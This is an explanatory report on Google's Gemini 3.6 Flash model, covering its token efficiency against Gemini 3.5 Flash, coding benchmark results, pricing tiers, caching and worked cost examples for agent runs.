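# Gemini 3.6 Flash: token efficiency, coding performance and pricing

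## What Gemini 3.6 Flash is and why Google aimed it at lower cost

Gemini 3.6 Flash is a large language model that Google released on 21 July 2026. It belongs to the Flash line, the middle tier of the Gemini family, between the small Flash-Lite models and the larger Pro models. Google promoted it mainly as a cheaper way to get work done. Google's launch post, *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, reported that the model used 17% fewer output tokens than Gemini 3.5 Flash on one broad set of tests and up to 65% fewer on a coding test, at a lower price per output token. Google also reported better results on several coding and office-work tests. But the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave the two models the same overall intelligence score in *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026).

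The model accepts text, images, audio, video and PDF files, and produces only text. Google's developer page, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), lists limits of 1,048,576 input tokens and 65,536 output tokens. One request can hold about 45 minutes of video with sound, or more than eight hours of audio, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*.

At launch, anyone could use the model in the Gemini app. Developers could use it through the Gemini API (the paid interface that lets other software send requests to the model), Google AI Studio, and Antigravity, Google's coding environment for agents. Companies could use it through the Gemini Enterprise app and the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which is part of Google Cloud.

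Google has disclosed little about how it made the model. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), states that the model is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash and refers readers to the older model's card for architecture, training data and hardware. It does not explain what Google changed to make the model use fewer tokens, so the evidence for the savings has to come from measurement.

The same card gives March 2026 as the knowledge cutoff, the date when the model's training data ends. Three weeks later, Google DeepMind repeated that date in *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the card for the next model, but warned that in some domains the model's knowledge may be limited to January 2025, in line with the rest of the Gemini 3 family. Since Google based 3.7 Flash on 3.6 Flash, the warning very probably applies to 3.6 Flash too. A developer who needs the current version of a software library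 should supply its documentation or switch on the model's search tool.

### Tokens, thinking and an agent's bill

A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, and Google bills by the token. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters, and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words. Input tokens are everything a customer's software sends to the model, including instructions, files and the conversation so far. Output tokens are everything the model generates. At 3.6 Flash's launch price of $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

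Much of the output that customers pay for is reasoning the model writes before it answers. Google bills these thinking tokens at the output rate, but the API does not return the reasoning by default. In a sample from Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking*, which uses the later 3.8 Flash, a small logic puzzle took 62 input tokens, 297 thinking tokens and 171 tokens for the visible answer. Thinking made up nearly two thirds of the billed output.

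Developers can adjust how much the model reasons with a setting called the thinking level, which on 3.6 Flash can be minimal, low, medium or high. Google Cloud's *Thinking* recommends minimal for simple tasks that gain nothing from long reasoning, and high for tasks such as multi-step planning or finding a subtle bug. At any level, the model still adjusts its reasoning to the difficulty of each request. Developers can also set a hard cap on output, but this is a poor way to save money because if the model reaches the cap while still thinking, the customer may get an empty answer and still pay for the thinking. The default level is medium, but Artificial Analysis ran its launch tests at high, so an application left on the default will not necessarily match the published scores or costs.

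All of this matters more for agents than for chat. An agent is a model run in a loop, where it plans, uses a tool, reads the result and continues until the task ends. A tool call is a request to run something outside the model, such as a command, a search or a file edit. The harness is the software around the model that carries out those calls and keeps the loop going.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a program that misreads dates. The harness sends the model the request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools, totaling 4,000 tokens. The model thinks briefly and writes a tool call to run the program's tests. The harness runs them and collects an error message. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the second request must contain everything in the first, plus the model's output and the error message. The numbers below are illustrative and assume that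 the model writes 500 tokens per turn and each tool result adds 1,500.

| Turn | The model's step | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls for a test run | 4,000 | 500 |
| 2 | Opens the faulty file | 6,000 | 500 |
| 3 | Edits the file | 8,000 | 500 |
| 4 | Calls for a second test run | 10,000 | 500 |
| 5 | Reports the fix | 12,000 | 500 |
| Total | | 40,000 | 2,500 |

The developer pays for the opening 4,000 tokens five times, once per turn. If a run starts with S tokens and grows by g tokens a turn, then n turns consume nS + g × n(n − 1)/2 input tokens, so for long runs the input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. If the agent had worked less efficiently and needed ten turns instead of five, the output would have doubled to 5,000 tokens, but the input would have more than tripled, to 130,000. At launch prices, the run would have cost about 23 cents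 instead of about 8 cents. Context caching, under which Google charges a tenth of the normal rate for stored input, reduces the extra cost but does not eliminate it.

A model can be expensive to run as an agent because it writes too much at each turn or because it takes too many turns. Gemini 3.5 Flash drew complaints about both.

### The trouble with Gemini 3.5 Flash

Flash models used to be the cheap option. When Google launched Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 at $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, Artificial Analysis (2025) rated it the most cost-efficient model at its level of intelligence. Its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, launched on 19 May 2026 at three times those prices, $1.50 and $9.

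Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) scored the model nine points above Gemini 3 Flash on the firm's Intelligence Index and measured it as about 70% faster. But running the index on it cost $1,552, 5.5 times as much as for Gemini 3 Flash and 75% more than for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belongs to a tier that is supposed to be more expensive.

The tripled price accounts for a factor of three in that 5.5-fold increase. The remaining factor of about 1.8 came from heavier token use, almost all of it input. Output was nearly level, at 73 million tokens against 72 million, while input rose mainly because 3.5 Flash took more turns in the agent tests, as in the ten-turn version of the example above. Google charged $2 and $12 for 3.1 Pro, so 3.5 Flash was a quarter cheaper per token but still cost more to run, which implies roughly 2.3 times the token use. Artificial Analysis did not include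 caching discounts in its cost figures until the following month, so $1,552 probably overstates what a customer with good caching would have paid.

DeepLearning.AI, an education company that publishes a weekly AI newsletter, concluded in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* that the Flash name no longer implied a clear cost advantage for developers running agents. Google had said that the model often ran at less than half the cost of competing models. Both claims could be true, since the model could cost less to run than other companies' models and still compare poorly on cost with Google's own.

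Developers also noticed the high token use. On Google's developer forum, in *Feedback on Gemini 3.5 Flash Token Efficiency and Model Selection*, a user who had run long agent sessions praised the model's work but found that it used tokens faster than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that usage stayed relatively high even at the low setting. In *thinkingLevel*, another developer reported that some calls with trivial prompts and the thinking level at low had used about 64,000 thinking tokens and returned no answer. At $9 per million tokens, each of those calls would have cost about 58 cents. The developer suspected an interaction with the search tool, and the problem went away after a switch to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These are only two people's accounts. The first agrees with Artificial Analysis's measurements, but the second looks more like a bug than general verbosity.

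Antigravity users had a related problem, because their subscriptions had usage limits that a wordy model used up sooner. According to Android Authority's *Google's latest attempt to fix token quotas is here*, Google raised the limits ninefold over two increases and still faced complaints. It then added a variant, Gemini 3.5 Flash (Low), which by Google's own figures generated around 45% fewer tokens than the original, now renamed Medium. Varun Mohan, a Google DeepMind director who works on Antigravity, conceded that the team had made the model good and fast at complex tasks but had a blind spot in measuring token use on simpler ones.

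Gemini 3.6 Flash addressed the problem more fully. In its API release notes, Google (2026) described the model as "resolving developer feedback around output verbosity". According to the launch post, it also needs fewer reasoning steps and tool calls to finish multi-step work, which would reduce input costs, where most of the extra tokens had been. Google also cut the output price from $9 to $7.50 and left the input price unchanged.

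"Lower cost" means lower than 3.5 Flash. At launch, 3.6 Flash still cost three times as much per input token as Gemini 3 Flash had, and two and a half times as much per output token. Google has temporarily halved the price, from August to the end of 2026, but it is still higher than Gemini 3 Flash's was.

### How to read the Artificial Analysis index

Many of the figures for this model, including Google's 17%, are based on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test scores. When 3.6 Flash came out, the index included nine tests, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the most weight to a test of office work (20%) and a test of tasks carried out through a computer's command line (16%). The firm also divides the total cost, time and output tokens by the number of tasks to get per-task averages. These averages are useful for comparing models, though a customer whose work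 looks nothing like the tests should expect different numbers.

Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the tests in its index as models get better at them, which shifts the scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash dropped from 55 in May 2026 to 50 in July because the firm had moved to version 4.1 in June, with harder agent tests and new weights. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51 in July but 38 by September, when the firm introduced version 4.3. Even small revisions can change scores. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 50 at launch, but Google listed it at 52 in August, after Artificial Analysis (2026) had changed its graders and corrected one of the tests. The index has since reached version 5.0.1, according to the firm's version history.

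Two scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version, so 3.6 Flash's score of 50 from July can't be compared with another model's score of 50 from November. Costs and token counts are also comparable only within a version, because different sets of tests take different amounts of work.

### From 3.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash

Google released a newer Flash model 23 days after 3.6 Flash. In *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, Shao (2026) contrasted this pace with the continued absence of a new flagship model. The dates below come from Google's release notes.

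| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 May | Gemini 3.5 Flash released |
| 21 July | Gemini 3.6 Flash released |
| 13 August | Gemini 3.7 Flash released |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash released |
| 8 October | Google withdraws 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash, and routes their requests to 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash |

Since the October change, an application that requests 3.5 Flash runs on 3.6 Flash, even if its owner did not choose the newer model. 3.6 Flash is still available on the Gemini API, though its immediate successor is not. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies Google's notices up to 3 December, lists no withdrawal notice for it. Google Cloud, however, gives 19 November 2026 as the model's retirement date on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, but notes that retired models may stay available through the Gemini API. Customers of the enterprise platform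 should check that they can still call the model before they plan work around it.

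## How many tokens it saves, and on what work

Gemini 3.6 Flash saves many output tokens on long coding tasks and few or none on short requests. At launch, Google reported savings of 17% on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and "up to 65%" on DeepSWE, Datacurve's test of long software engineering tasks. Jacey (2026), in *Gemini 3.6 Flash Thinking Levels*, measured short tasks on launch day for EvoLink, which sells access to AI models. The table gives average output tokens per task.

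| Work | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 276,000 | 97,000 | −65% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 28,000 | 23,000 | −17% |
| Jacey's nine short tasks, high thinking | 920 | 860 | −6% |
| Jacey's nine short tasks, medium thinking | 770 | 780 | +2% |

The saving grows with the length of the task. These measurements are too few, and their methods too different, to give a formula for predicting the saving on a new job.

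### The 17% on mixed work

The 17% is an average over the whole index. Reports at launch gave averages of about 28,000 output tokens per task for 3.5 Flash and about 23,000 for 3.6 Flash. That is a drop of 17.9%, but both averages are rounded to the nearest thousand, so the true figure could be from about 15% to 21%.

Jacey pointed out that Artificial Analysis's totals for the full set of tests fell from 75 million output tokens for the older model to 59 million for the newer one, a reduction of 21%. Rounding doesn't explain the gap between 17% and 21%, and Jacey found no public explanation for it. By either figure, the saving on the index was roughly a fifth.

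The index mixes very different kinds of work. In July it included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions that a model answers in one go, and GDPval-AA, in which the model works as an agent on office tasks. A customer who does only one of these kinds of work could save much more or less than 17%.

### The 65% on long coding tasks

DeepSWE gives models programming tasks that take dozens of steps. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, every model attempts all 113 tasks four times at a stated thinking level, and the data include the mean number of output tokens.

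The figure for 3.5 Flash comes from Datacurve's own leaderboard. A copy dated 20 June 2026, shared on Hacker News in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026), lists the model at 276,000 output tokens and 86 steps per task. A 65% reduction would leave 96,600 tokens, which matches the figure of about 97,000 that circulated for 3.6 Flash. The copy predates 3.6 Flash, so the evidence for the newer model's token use is Google's percentage.

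Some coverage left the thousands out of the token counts. *Google Cuts Gemini 3.6 Flash Tokens for Coding Tasks* (Horsey, 2026), an article on Geeky Gadgets, reported a fall "from 276 to 97" tokens. Spread over 86 steps, 276 tokens would leave the model about three per step, hardly enough to name a file. The percentage reduction is the same either way, but a budget based on Horsey's counts would be too small by a factor of a thousand.

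Google's launch post also reported that 3.6 Flash solved 49% of DeepSWE tasks and 3.5 Flash solved 37%. These scores are compatible with the "up to 65%" figure, which measures the reduction in output tokens. The blogger Sébastien objected, in a note on the model, that nothing in the post reconciles the scores with that figure. Dividing each model's tokens per task by its share of tasks solved gives about 746,000 output tokens per solved task for 3.5 Flash and 198,000 for 3.6 Flash, a reduction of 73%.

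Sébastien also advised readers to rely on the 17%, since the 65% comes from a single favorable benchmark. That is sensible for mixed work. DeepSWE is more relevant to a team whose agents mostly do long programming jobs, because it is closer to what they do. But Google says "up to" 65%, so that figure is the top of its range and a poor one to budget on.

The saving is so large partly because 3.5 Flash was unusually wordy. It produced more output per task than any of the other eight models on the June leaderboard, some of which appear below. The last column shows tokens per step.

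| Model | Output tokens per task | Steps per task | Output tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 276,000 | 86 | 3,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 196,000 | 81 | 2,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 135,000 | 120 | 1,100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 119,000 | 88 | 1,400 |
| GLM 5.2 | 78,000 | 129 | 600 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46,000 | 82 | 600 |

At 97,000 tokens, 3.6 Flash would fall between Claude Fable 5 and GLM 5.2, which moves the model from the top of the list for token use to about the middle. GPT-5.5 still used less than half as many tokens.

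### Where the saving comes from

Google's developer guide, *What's new in Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite*, attributes the lower token use to fewer reasoning steps, conversational turns and tool calls, and to less "execution loop spiraling", in which an agent keeps repeating itself without getting closer to finishing. For example, an agent fixing a bug might edit a file, run the tests, get the same error and then try almost the same edit again, adding output tokens each time. Google also reports fewer unwanted edits, so the agent has less to undo later.

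A run's total output is the number of steps multiplied by the average number of tokens the model writes per step, so savings on the two compound. If 3.6 Flash took 30% fewer steps than 3.5 Flash on DeepSWE and wrote half as many tokens per step, it would need about 60 steps of 1,600 tokens, or 96,000 tokens in all. That is 65% fewer than 3.5 Flash.

Those step counts are only an illustration, but the leaderboard suggests that 3.6 Flash writes less per step as well as taking fewer steps. Gemini 3.5 Flash took 86 steps, near the low end of a range from 70 to 149. If 3.6 Flash still wrote 3,200 tokens per step, it would reach 97,000 tokens in about 30 steps, fewer than half as many as any model on the list took. It's more likely that much of the saving came from shorter reasoning at each step.

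Short questions offer much less to save because they usually take one turn, with no extra turns or loops to cut. Batra (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini Omni*, gave 3.5 Flash a trivial puzzle with a one-token answer, and the model used 245 thinking tokens at low, 302 at medium and 387 at high. A successor that did no thinking would have saved fewer than 400 tokens on that puzzle, compared with an average saving of about 179,000 tokens per task on DeepSWE.

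Jacey's measurements fit this explanation. The nine tasks involved extracting data from documents, making a few tool calls in sequence, and finding and fixing bugs, with inputs of roughly 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. Jacey ran each task three times at each setting. At medium, the default level, 3.6 Flash wrote 1.7% more output than 3.5 Flash, and at high it wrote 6.4% less. Jacey also cited an aibenchy test of 22 short benchmark questions, in which 3.6 Flash used 66.2% more thinking tokens than 3.5 Flash at medium. EvoLink has a commercial interest in customers measuring and comparing models, but Jacey published the method and the counts, and the result at medium is unfavorable to the new model.

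3.6 Flash more often runs a diagnostic script before it changes anything. According to Google's developer guide, this improves accuracy on complex tasks but can add exploratory steps to routine frontend work (the parts of a website or app that users see). A team that mostly makes small changes to web pages may therefore not save tokens, which it can check by measuring its own use.

### What the percentages leave out

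The 17% and 65% figures exclude input tokens, which can make up most of an agent's bill. On the June leaderboard, 3.5 Flash cost $7.34 per DeepSWE task. Output, at $9 per million tokens, accounted for about $2.48 of that, so roughly two thirds of the bill was input. Cutting output by 65% and changing nothing else would have lowered the total by about 22%. The headline of VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash model cuts AI agent token costs* overstated Google's claim by applying the 65% to costs.

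Input may also have fallen, depending on how the model came to use fewer output tokens. Taking fewer turns reduces input sharply. In the earlier date bug example, finishing in five turns instead of ten cut it by 69%. Writing less within each turn has a smaller effect, since files and tool results remain in the conversation.

On the Artificial Analysis index, 3.6 Flash seems to have used about as many input tokens as 3.5 Flash, unless the two models used caching very differently. The average cost per task fell from 59 cents to 50 cents, while the output portion fell from about 25 cents to 17 cents. That leaves about 34 cents for input with 3.5 Flash and 33 cents with 3.6 Flash. This is some evidence that the reduction in turns was small on that mix of tests, though not necessarily on DeepSWE.

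Different thinking levels also complicate the DeepSWE comparison. Jacey noted that Google's published results used 3.5 Flash at medium and 3.6 Flash at high. Higher levels normally produce more output, and Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* describes high as allowing extended thoughts and function calls. If the 65% comes from the same runs as the scores, 3.6 Flash used far fewer tokens despite the higher setting, and a comparison at equal levels might show a larger saving. But these results don't separate the effect of the model from that of the thinking level.

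Lowering the thinking level can save more tokens than changing the model did. On Jacey's nine tasks, 3.6 Flash wrote 7,024 output tokens in total at medium, 2,151 at low (69% fewer) and 1,162 at minimal, and it got every task right at all three levels. But Jacey also found three harder tasks where minimal did much worse. In these, something went wrong partway through a series of tool calls and the model had to add a step of its own, such as a retry. It succeeded in 2 of 15 attempts at minimal, compared with 10 of 15 at both low and medium. An application that does simple extraction could probably use a lower level, but an agent that has to recover from errors needs testing first.

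The saving may also depend on the harness. Datacurve runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness, so that the results are comparable. A commercial coding tool may send longer instructions, offer different tools or retry failed steps automatically, all of which change how many turns the model takes and how much it writes.

Token use also varies a lot between calls, so averages can mislead. When Jacey sent one coding request three times at the high setting, the model used 331, 538 and 347 thinking tokens. At the minimal setting, 101 of Jacey's 102 calls to 3.6 Flash used no thinking tokens, but the other used 62,916, which raised the average to 617. That call resembles the complaint about 3.5 Flash using 64,000 thinking tokens on trivial prompts, so Google may not have completely fixed the problem.

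### Measuring the saving on one's own work

Published results range from 65% fewer output tokens on DeepSWE to 66% more thinking tokens on aibenchy's short questions, so a team should test its own tasks. Google now routes Gemini API requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash, so calling both names there compares 3.6 Flash with itself. To find out what it saved by leaving 3.5 Flash, a team needs usage records from before 8 October 2026. It can still compare 3.6 Flash directly with a model that is available, such as 3.8 Flash.

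1. Choose 20 or 30 real tasks in roughly the proportions in which they occur, including some of the longest. Save the prompts, files and starting conditions so that every run begins from the same place.
2. Use the same harness, tools, time limit and output cap for both models. Set the thinking level explicitly, even when it is the default, and compare the models at the same level.
3. Run each task at least three times on each model, and five or more times if it is a long agent task. Keep the failed and runaway runs, because Google bills for those too.
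4. Record the usage data that the API returns with every response, and add up all the requests in a run. Keep input, cached input, thinking and visible output in separate columns. The thinking count appears as `thoughts_token_count` in Batra's results and as `total_thought_tokens` in Jacey's instructions. Add thinking to visible output to get the billed output. Counting the words in the final answer would miss most of it.
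5. Check whether each run solved its task. A model that gives up early will look efficient if tokens are the only measure.
6. Add up the output tokens for each model across all runs. The saving is 1 minus the new model's total divided by the old model's total. Do the same for input, and then divide each model's totals by the number of runs that solved their task.

Totals matter in the last step because averaging the percentage change for each task gives short tasks too much weight. If one task rises from 800 output tokens to 900 and another falls from 200,000 to 100,000, the average change is a saving of about 19%, but total output falls by almost 50%, and Google bills for the total. The median run for each task is also useful. If the total falls sharply while the median hardly moves, most of the saving came from avoiding a few runaway runs, and a small test may not show how often those happen.

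## Working out what a job costs

A job's cost is the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the number of output tokens times the output price. In December 2026, Google charges $0.75 for every million tokens of input to Gemini 3.6 Flash and $3.75 for every million tokens of output. These introductory prices are half of what Google charged at launch, and they end on 31 December. A budget for 2027 should use the list prices of $1.50 and $7.50.

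### The price list

On 9 August 2026, Google's price page still showed the launch prices. By 15 August, two days after the release of Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google had halved them for both models until the end of the year. Google showed the same schedule in October, and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* also showed it on 30 November.

Prices are in US dollars per million tokens unless the row gives another unit.

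| Charge | Launch to mid-August 2026 | Mid-August to 31 December 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: input | $1.50 | $0.75 | $1.50 |
| Standard: cached input | $0.15 | $0.075 | $0.15 |
| Standard: output | $7.50 | $3.75 | $7.50 |
| Batch or flex: input | $0.75 | $0.375 | $0.75 |
| Batch or flex: cached input | $0.075 | $0.0375 | $0.075 |
| Batch or flex: output | $3.75 | $1.875 | $3.75 |
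| Priority: input | $2.70 | $1.35 | $2.70 |
| Priority: cached input | $0.27 | $0.135 | $0.27 |
| Priority: output | $13.50 | $6.75 | $13.50 |
| Cache storage, per million tokens per hour | $1.00 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Google Search, per 1,000 queries after 5,000 free each month | $14 | $14 | $14 |

Batch and flex both cost half the standard price, but results take longer. With batch, a customer submits many requests together and gets the results within 24 hours. According to the website WPlaybook, flex takes 1 to 15 minutes but works like an ordinary request, so developers don't have to redesign their software to use it. Priority costs 80% more than standard. When Google introduced flex and priority in April 2026, the news site Parameter described priority as a service for critical work that can't wait.

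The rates are the same for text, images, audio and video. They also stay the same for long requests, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro's input price doubles once a request passes 200,000 tokens. The model has a free tier, but Google uses the content sent through it to improve its products.

Google Cloud's enterprise platform charges 10% more for requests to a non-global endpoint (one tied to a particular region). It gives the introductory discount as credits worth half of net spending, so an invoice may show the full price first and the credits separately. The price list still included 3.6 Flash eleven days after the model's retirement date there, but it also included other models that Google has withdrawn elsewhere, so a listed price doesn't prove that customers can still call the model.

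### From tokens to dollars

The cost of a job is the sum of five parts:

Cost = (fresh input × input rate) + (cached input × cached rate) + (output × output rate) + storage + search

Fresh input is text billed at the full input rate, and cached input is repeated text that qualifies for a lower rate. Output includes thinking tokens. The storage cost is the number of cached tokens multiplied by the hours they stay in the cache and the hourly rate. Prices are per million tokens, so the token counts must first be divided by a million.

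The agent from the earlier example, which fixed a date bug in five turns, used 40,000 input tokens and 2,500 output tokens. At list price and without caching, the input costs 6.0 cents and the output 1.9 cents, for a total of 7.9 cents. But 28,000 of those input tokens were repeats of text the agent had already sent on an earlier turn. If the harness caches all of them, the bill becomes:

- 12,000 fresh input tokens at $1.50 per million: 1.8 cents
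- 28,000 cached input tokens at $0.15 per million: 0.4 cents
- 2,500 output tokens at $7.50 per million: 1.9 cents

That comes to 4.1 cents, about half the uncached cost. Cache storage would add about a tenth of a cent if the harness kept 12,000 tokens for five minutes. Real agents will save less when some repeated text misses the cache.

A customer can also store a long document and ask many questions about it. *Gemini API Pricing in 2026*, a guide on the blogging platform Hashnode, explains that the customer registers the text once and then pays the cached rate for each reuse. At list price, each reuse saves $1.35 per million tokens, and storage costs $1.00 per million tokens per hour. Storage therefore saves money if the software reuses the text about once an hour or more. The break-even point is the same at the introductory price, because Google halved all three rates.

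Search can cost more than the tokens. All Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models share one free allowance per customer, after which each query costs 1.4 cents. Google bills for every query the model makes, and one request can lead to several. Three searches would add 4.2 cents to the date bug run, doubling its cost. Google Cloud doesn't add the text that a search returns to the input tokens it bills for.

### The two cuts of 17%

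When Google replaced 3.5 Flash with 3.6 Flash, it reduced spending on output in two ways that are easy to confuse because the percentages are so close. The newer model used 17% fewer output tokens on the Artificial Analysis index, and Google cut the output price by 16.7%, from $9.00 to $7.50 per million tokens. The price cut applied to every output token, but the token saving varies from job to job.

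The savings from using fewer tokens and from the lower price compound. If a team was spending $1,000 a month on output with 3.5 Flash, using 17% fewer tokens would reduce that to $830, and the lower price would reduce it further to about $692, a drop of about 31% in output spending. The Hashnode guide also gives 31%, and points out that the pricing page doesn't show the saving from using fewer tokens.

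The input price did not change at launch, so the 31% saving applies only to output spending. If output made up 40% of a team's spending on 3.5 Flash, the total would fall by about 12%. If the team's tasks were too short to save any tokens, it would get only the price cut, and the total would fall by about 7%.

### What happened to cost per task

On DeepSWE, the test of long programming tasks, spending on output fell sharply. The estimates below multiply the average output tokens per task by each model's list price. They have the same weaknesses as the token counts, including Google's "up to" wording and the different thinking levels.

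| Estimated output spending on DeepSWE | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per task | $2.48 | $0.73 | −71% |
| Per solved task | $6.71 | $1.48 | −78% |

The second row is the first divided by the share of tasks each model solved, 37% and 49%. A hundred attempts with 3.6 Flash would cost about $73 in output and solve 49 tasks, or $1.48 per solved task. The introductory price halves 3.6 Flash's output cost to about $0.36 per attempt and $0.74 per solved task.

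These figures cover only part of the bill. On theanonymousone's copy of the leaderboard, 3.5 Flash cost $7.34 per task, of which about $4.86 was for input. That would buy 3.2 million fresh input tokens or 32 million cached ones, which gives some idea of how much an agent rereads over 86 steps. If 3.6 Flash needed just as much input, it would cost about $5.58 per task, only 24% less. The cost per solved task would fall further, from $19.84 to about $11.39, because 3.6 Flash solves more tasks. Both figures would be lower if it took fewer turns. Buyers can look for the measured total in Epoch AI's data export, which includes the mean cost of each configuration on the leaderboard.

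Cost per solved task is the better guide to value, but it leaves out the cost of checking which attempts succeeded. Most companies don't have an automatic check for every task, as DeepSWE does. If checking each attempt takes $10 of a developer's time, that adds about $27 per solved task at a 37% success rate and about $20 at 49%. When developers have to check attempts themselves, a higher success rate can save more money than lower token costs.

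The total cost fell much less on Artificial Analysis's index. In the table, the output part is the average number of output tokens multiplied by the output price, and the input part is the rest of the total.

| Cost per task on the index | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Output (estimate) | $0.25 | $0.17 |
| Input (estimate) | $0.34 | $0.33 |
| Total | $0.59 | $0.50 |

Input already made up more than half of the older model's bill, so cutting output spending by nearly a third reduced the total only modestly. Input now makes up about two thirds of the bill.

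Artificial Analysis described the fall in cost as about 18%, but going from $0.59 to $0.50 is a fall of 15%, which is the safer figure for budgeting. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because the largest possible fall between costs that round to those figures is just under 17%. The firm may have divided the 9 cents by the new cost instead of the old one, since $0.59 is 18% more than $0.50.

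### A test where 3.6 Flash cost more

In its launch post, Google claimed that 3.6 Flash "reduces the overall cost per agentic task". The index supports this for its own mix of work, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results contradict it. Vals AI, a firm that tests AI models, ran 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash on 500 real bug reports and feature requests from public software projects. The two models solved nearly the same share, but 3.6 Flash cost 25% more, at an average of $1.19 per test compared with $0.95 for 3.5 Flash.

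The reason was token use. Vals AI counted 2.53 million tokens per test for 3.6 Flash and 1.40 million for 3.5 Flash. Most of these must be input tokens, because even on DeepSWE's longer tasks the models wrote only 97,000 and 276,000 output tokens. Vals AI doesn't break down the totals, but the newer model probably took more turns and so reread its files and tool results more often. That would fit Google's warning that the model runs more diagnostic scripts before it changes anything.

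Caching also has a large effect on cost. At $1.19 for 2.53 million tokens, 3.6 Flash cost an average of $0.47 per million, less than a third of the list price for fresh input. If Vals AI paid list price, at least three quarters of those tokens must have been cached, and each run would have cost more than $3.79 without caching.

This is one test, run in a very simple harness with each provider's default settings, and Vals AI has since retired it because the best models solve nearly all of its tasks. But those tasks are closer to everyday bug fixing than DeepSWE's are, so 3.6 Flash may not have lowered the bill for teams that do this kind of work.

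### Rivals' prices in July 2026

When Google launched the model, Google DeepMind published a comparison with three competitors: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The table below puts the July list prices from that comparison next to Vals AI's measurements. The last column is an estimate of the cost per solved test, calculated by dividing the cost per test by the share of tests solved.

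| Model | Input price | Output price | Tokens per test | Cost per test | Cost per solved test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | $1.50 | $7.50 | 2.53 million | $1.19 | $1.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 | 0.78 million | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | 0.75 million | $0.54 | $0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $3.00 | $15.00 | 2.94 million | $1.49 | $1.87 |

Claude Sonnet 5 had a discounted price of $2 and $10 in July. The discount ended on 31 August, according to *what gets built at half price*, an article by TinyFish, a company that makes web-browsing agents.

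Whether 3.6 Flash or Grok 4.5 is cheaper depends partly on a job's mix of input and output tokens, because Grok's input costs more and its output costs less. If both models used the same number of tokens and neither used caching, 3.6 Flash would be cheaper for any job with more than three input tokens per output token. Most agent work is well above that ratio. The date bug run had 16 input tokens per output token and would have cost 7.9 cents with 3.6 Flash and 9.5 cents with Grok.

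Models use different numbers of tokens for the same job, which a price list doesn't show. In Vals AI's test, Grok 4.5 used 70% fewer tokens than 3.6 Flash and cost less than half as much, even though its average cost per token was about 50% higher. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so a million tokens may hold more text for one model than for another.

Luna's $0.04 cost works out to about $0.05 per million tokens, a twentieth of the model's July input price, which is hard to explain with caching alone. OpenAI may have cut the price before the test, or the $0.04 figure may be wrong. Even at its July price, Luna would very likely have cost less than 3.6 Flash, because it was cheaper per token and used less than a third as many tokens on this test.

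Since August, 3.6 Flash's introductory price has been lower than all of these July prices. Rivals' prices may also have changed, so anyone choosing a model now should check them again.

### Ways to lower the bill

Batch, flex and caching are the most predictable savings because they don't change what the model does. They also combine, since cached input is half price on batch and flex too. The date bug run would cost:

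| Five-turn run | Introductory price | List price |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no caching | 3.9 cents | 7.9 cents |
| Standard, all repeated input cached | 2.0 cents | 4.1 cents |
| Flex, all repeated input cached | 1.0 cent | 2.0 cents |

Flex suits an agent that works in the background, but the delay applies to each request. If every turn took 15 minutes, a five-turn run would take 75 minutes. Batch is better for work that needs only one request per item, such as labeling thousands of documents overnight. An agent can't easily use Batch because each turn depends on the previous result.

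The cache reuses openings that repeat across requests, so it works best when a request starts with text that stays the same, such as instructions, tool descriptions and reference files, and ends with text that changes, such as the current time. Developers can check whether this works by looking at the number of cached tokens in the API's usage data.

Reducing the number of turns and keeping tool results short both save more than trimming the final answer. If a command prints 20,000 tokens of test logs, every later request includes them, so ten further turns add 200,000 input tokens. Those would cost 30 cents at the full list rate, or 3 cents if they were all cached. Printing only the failed tests would avoid most of that cost.

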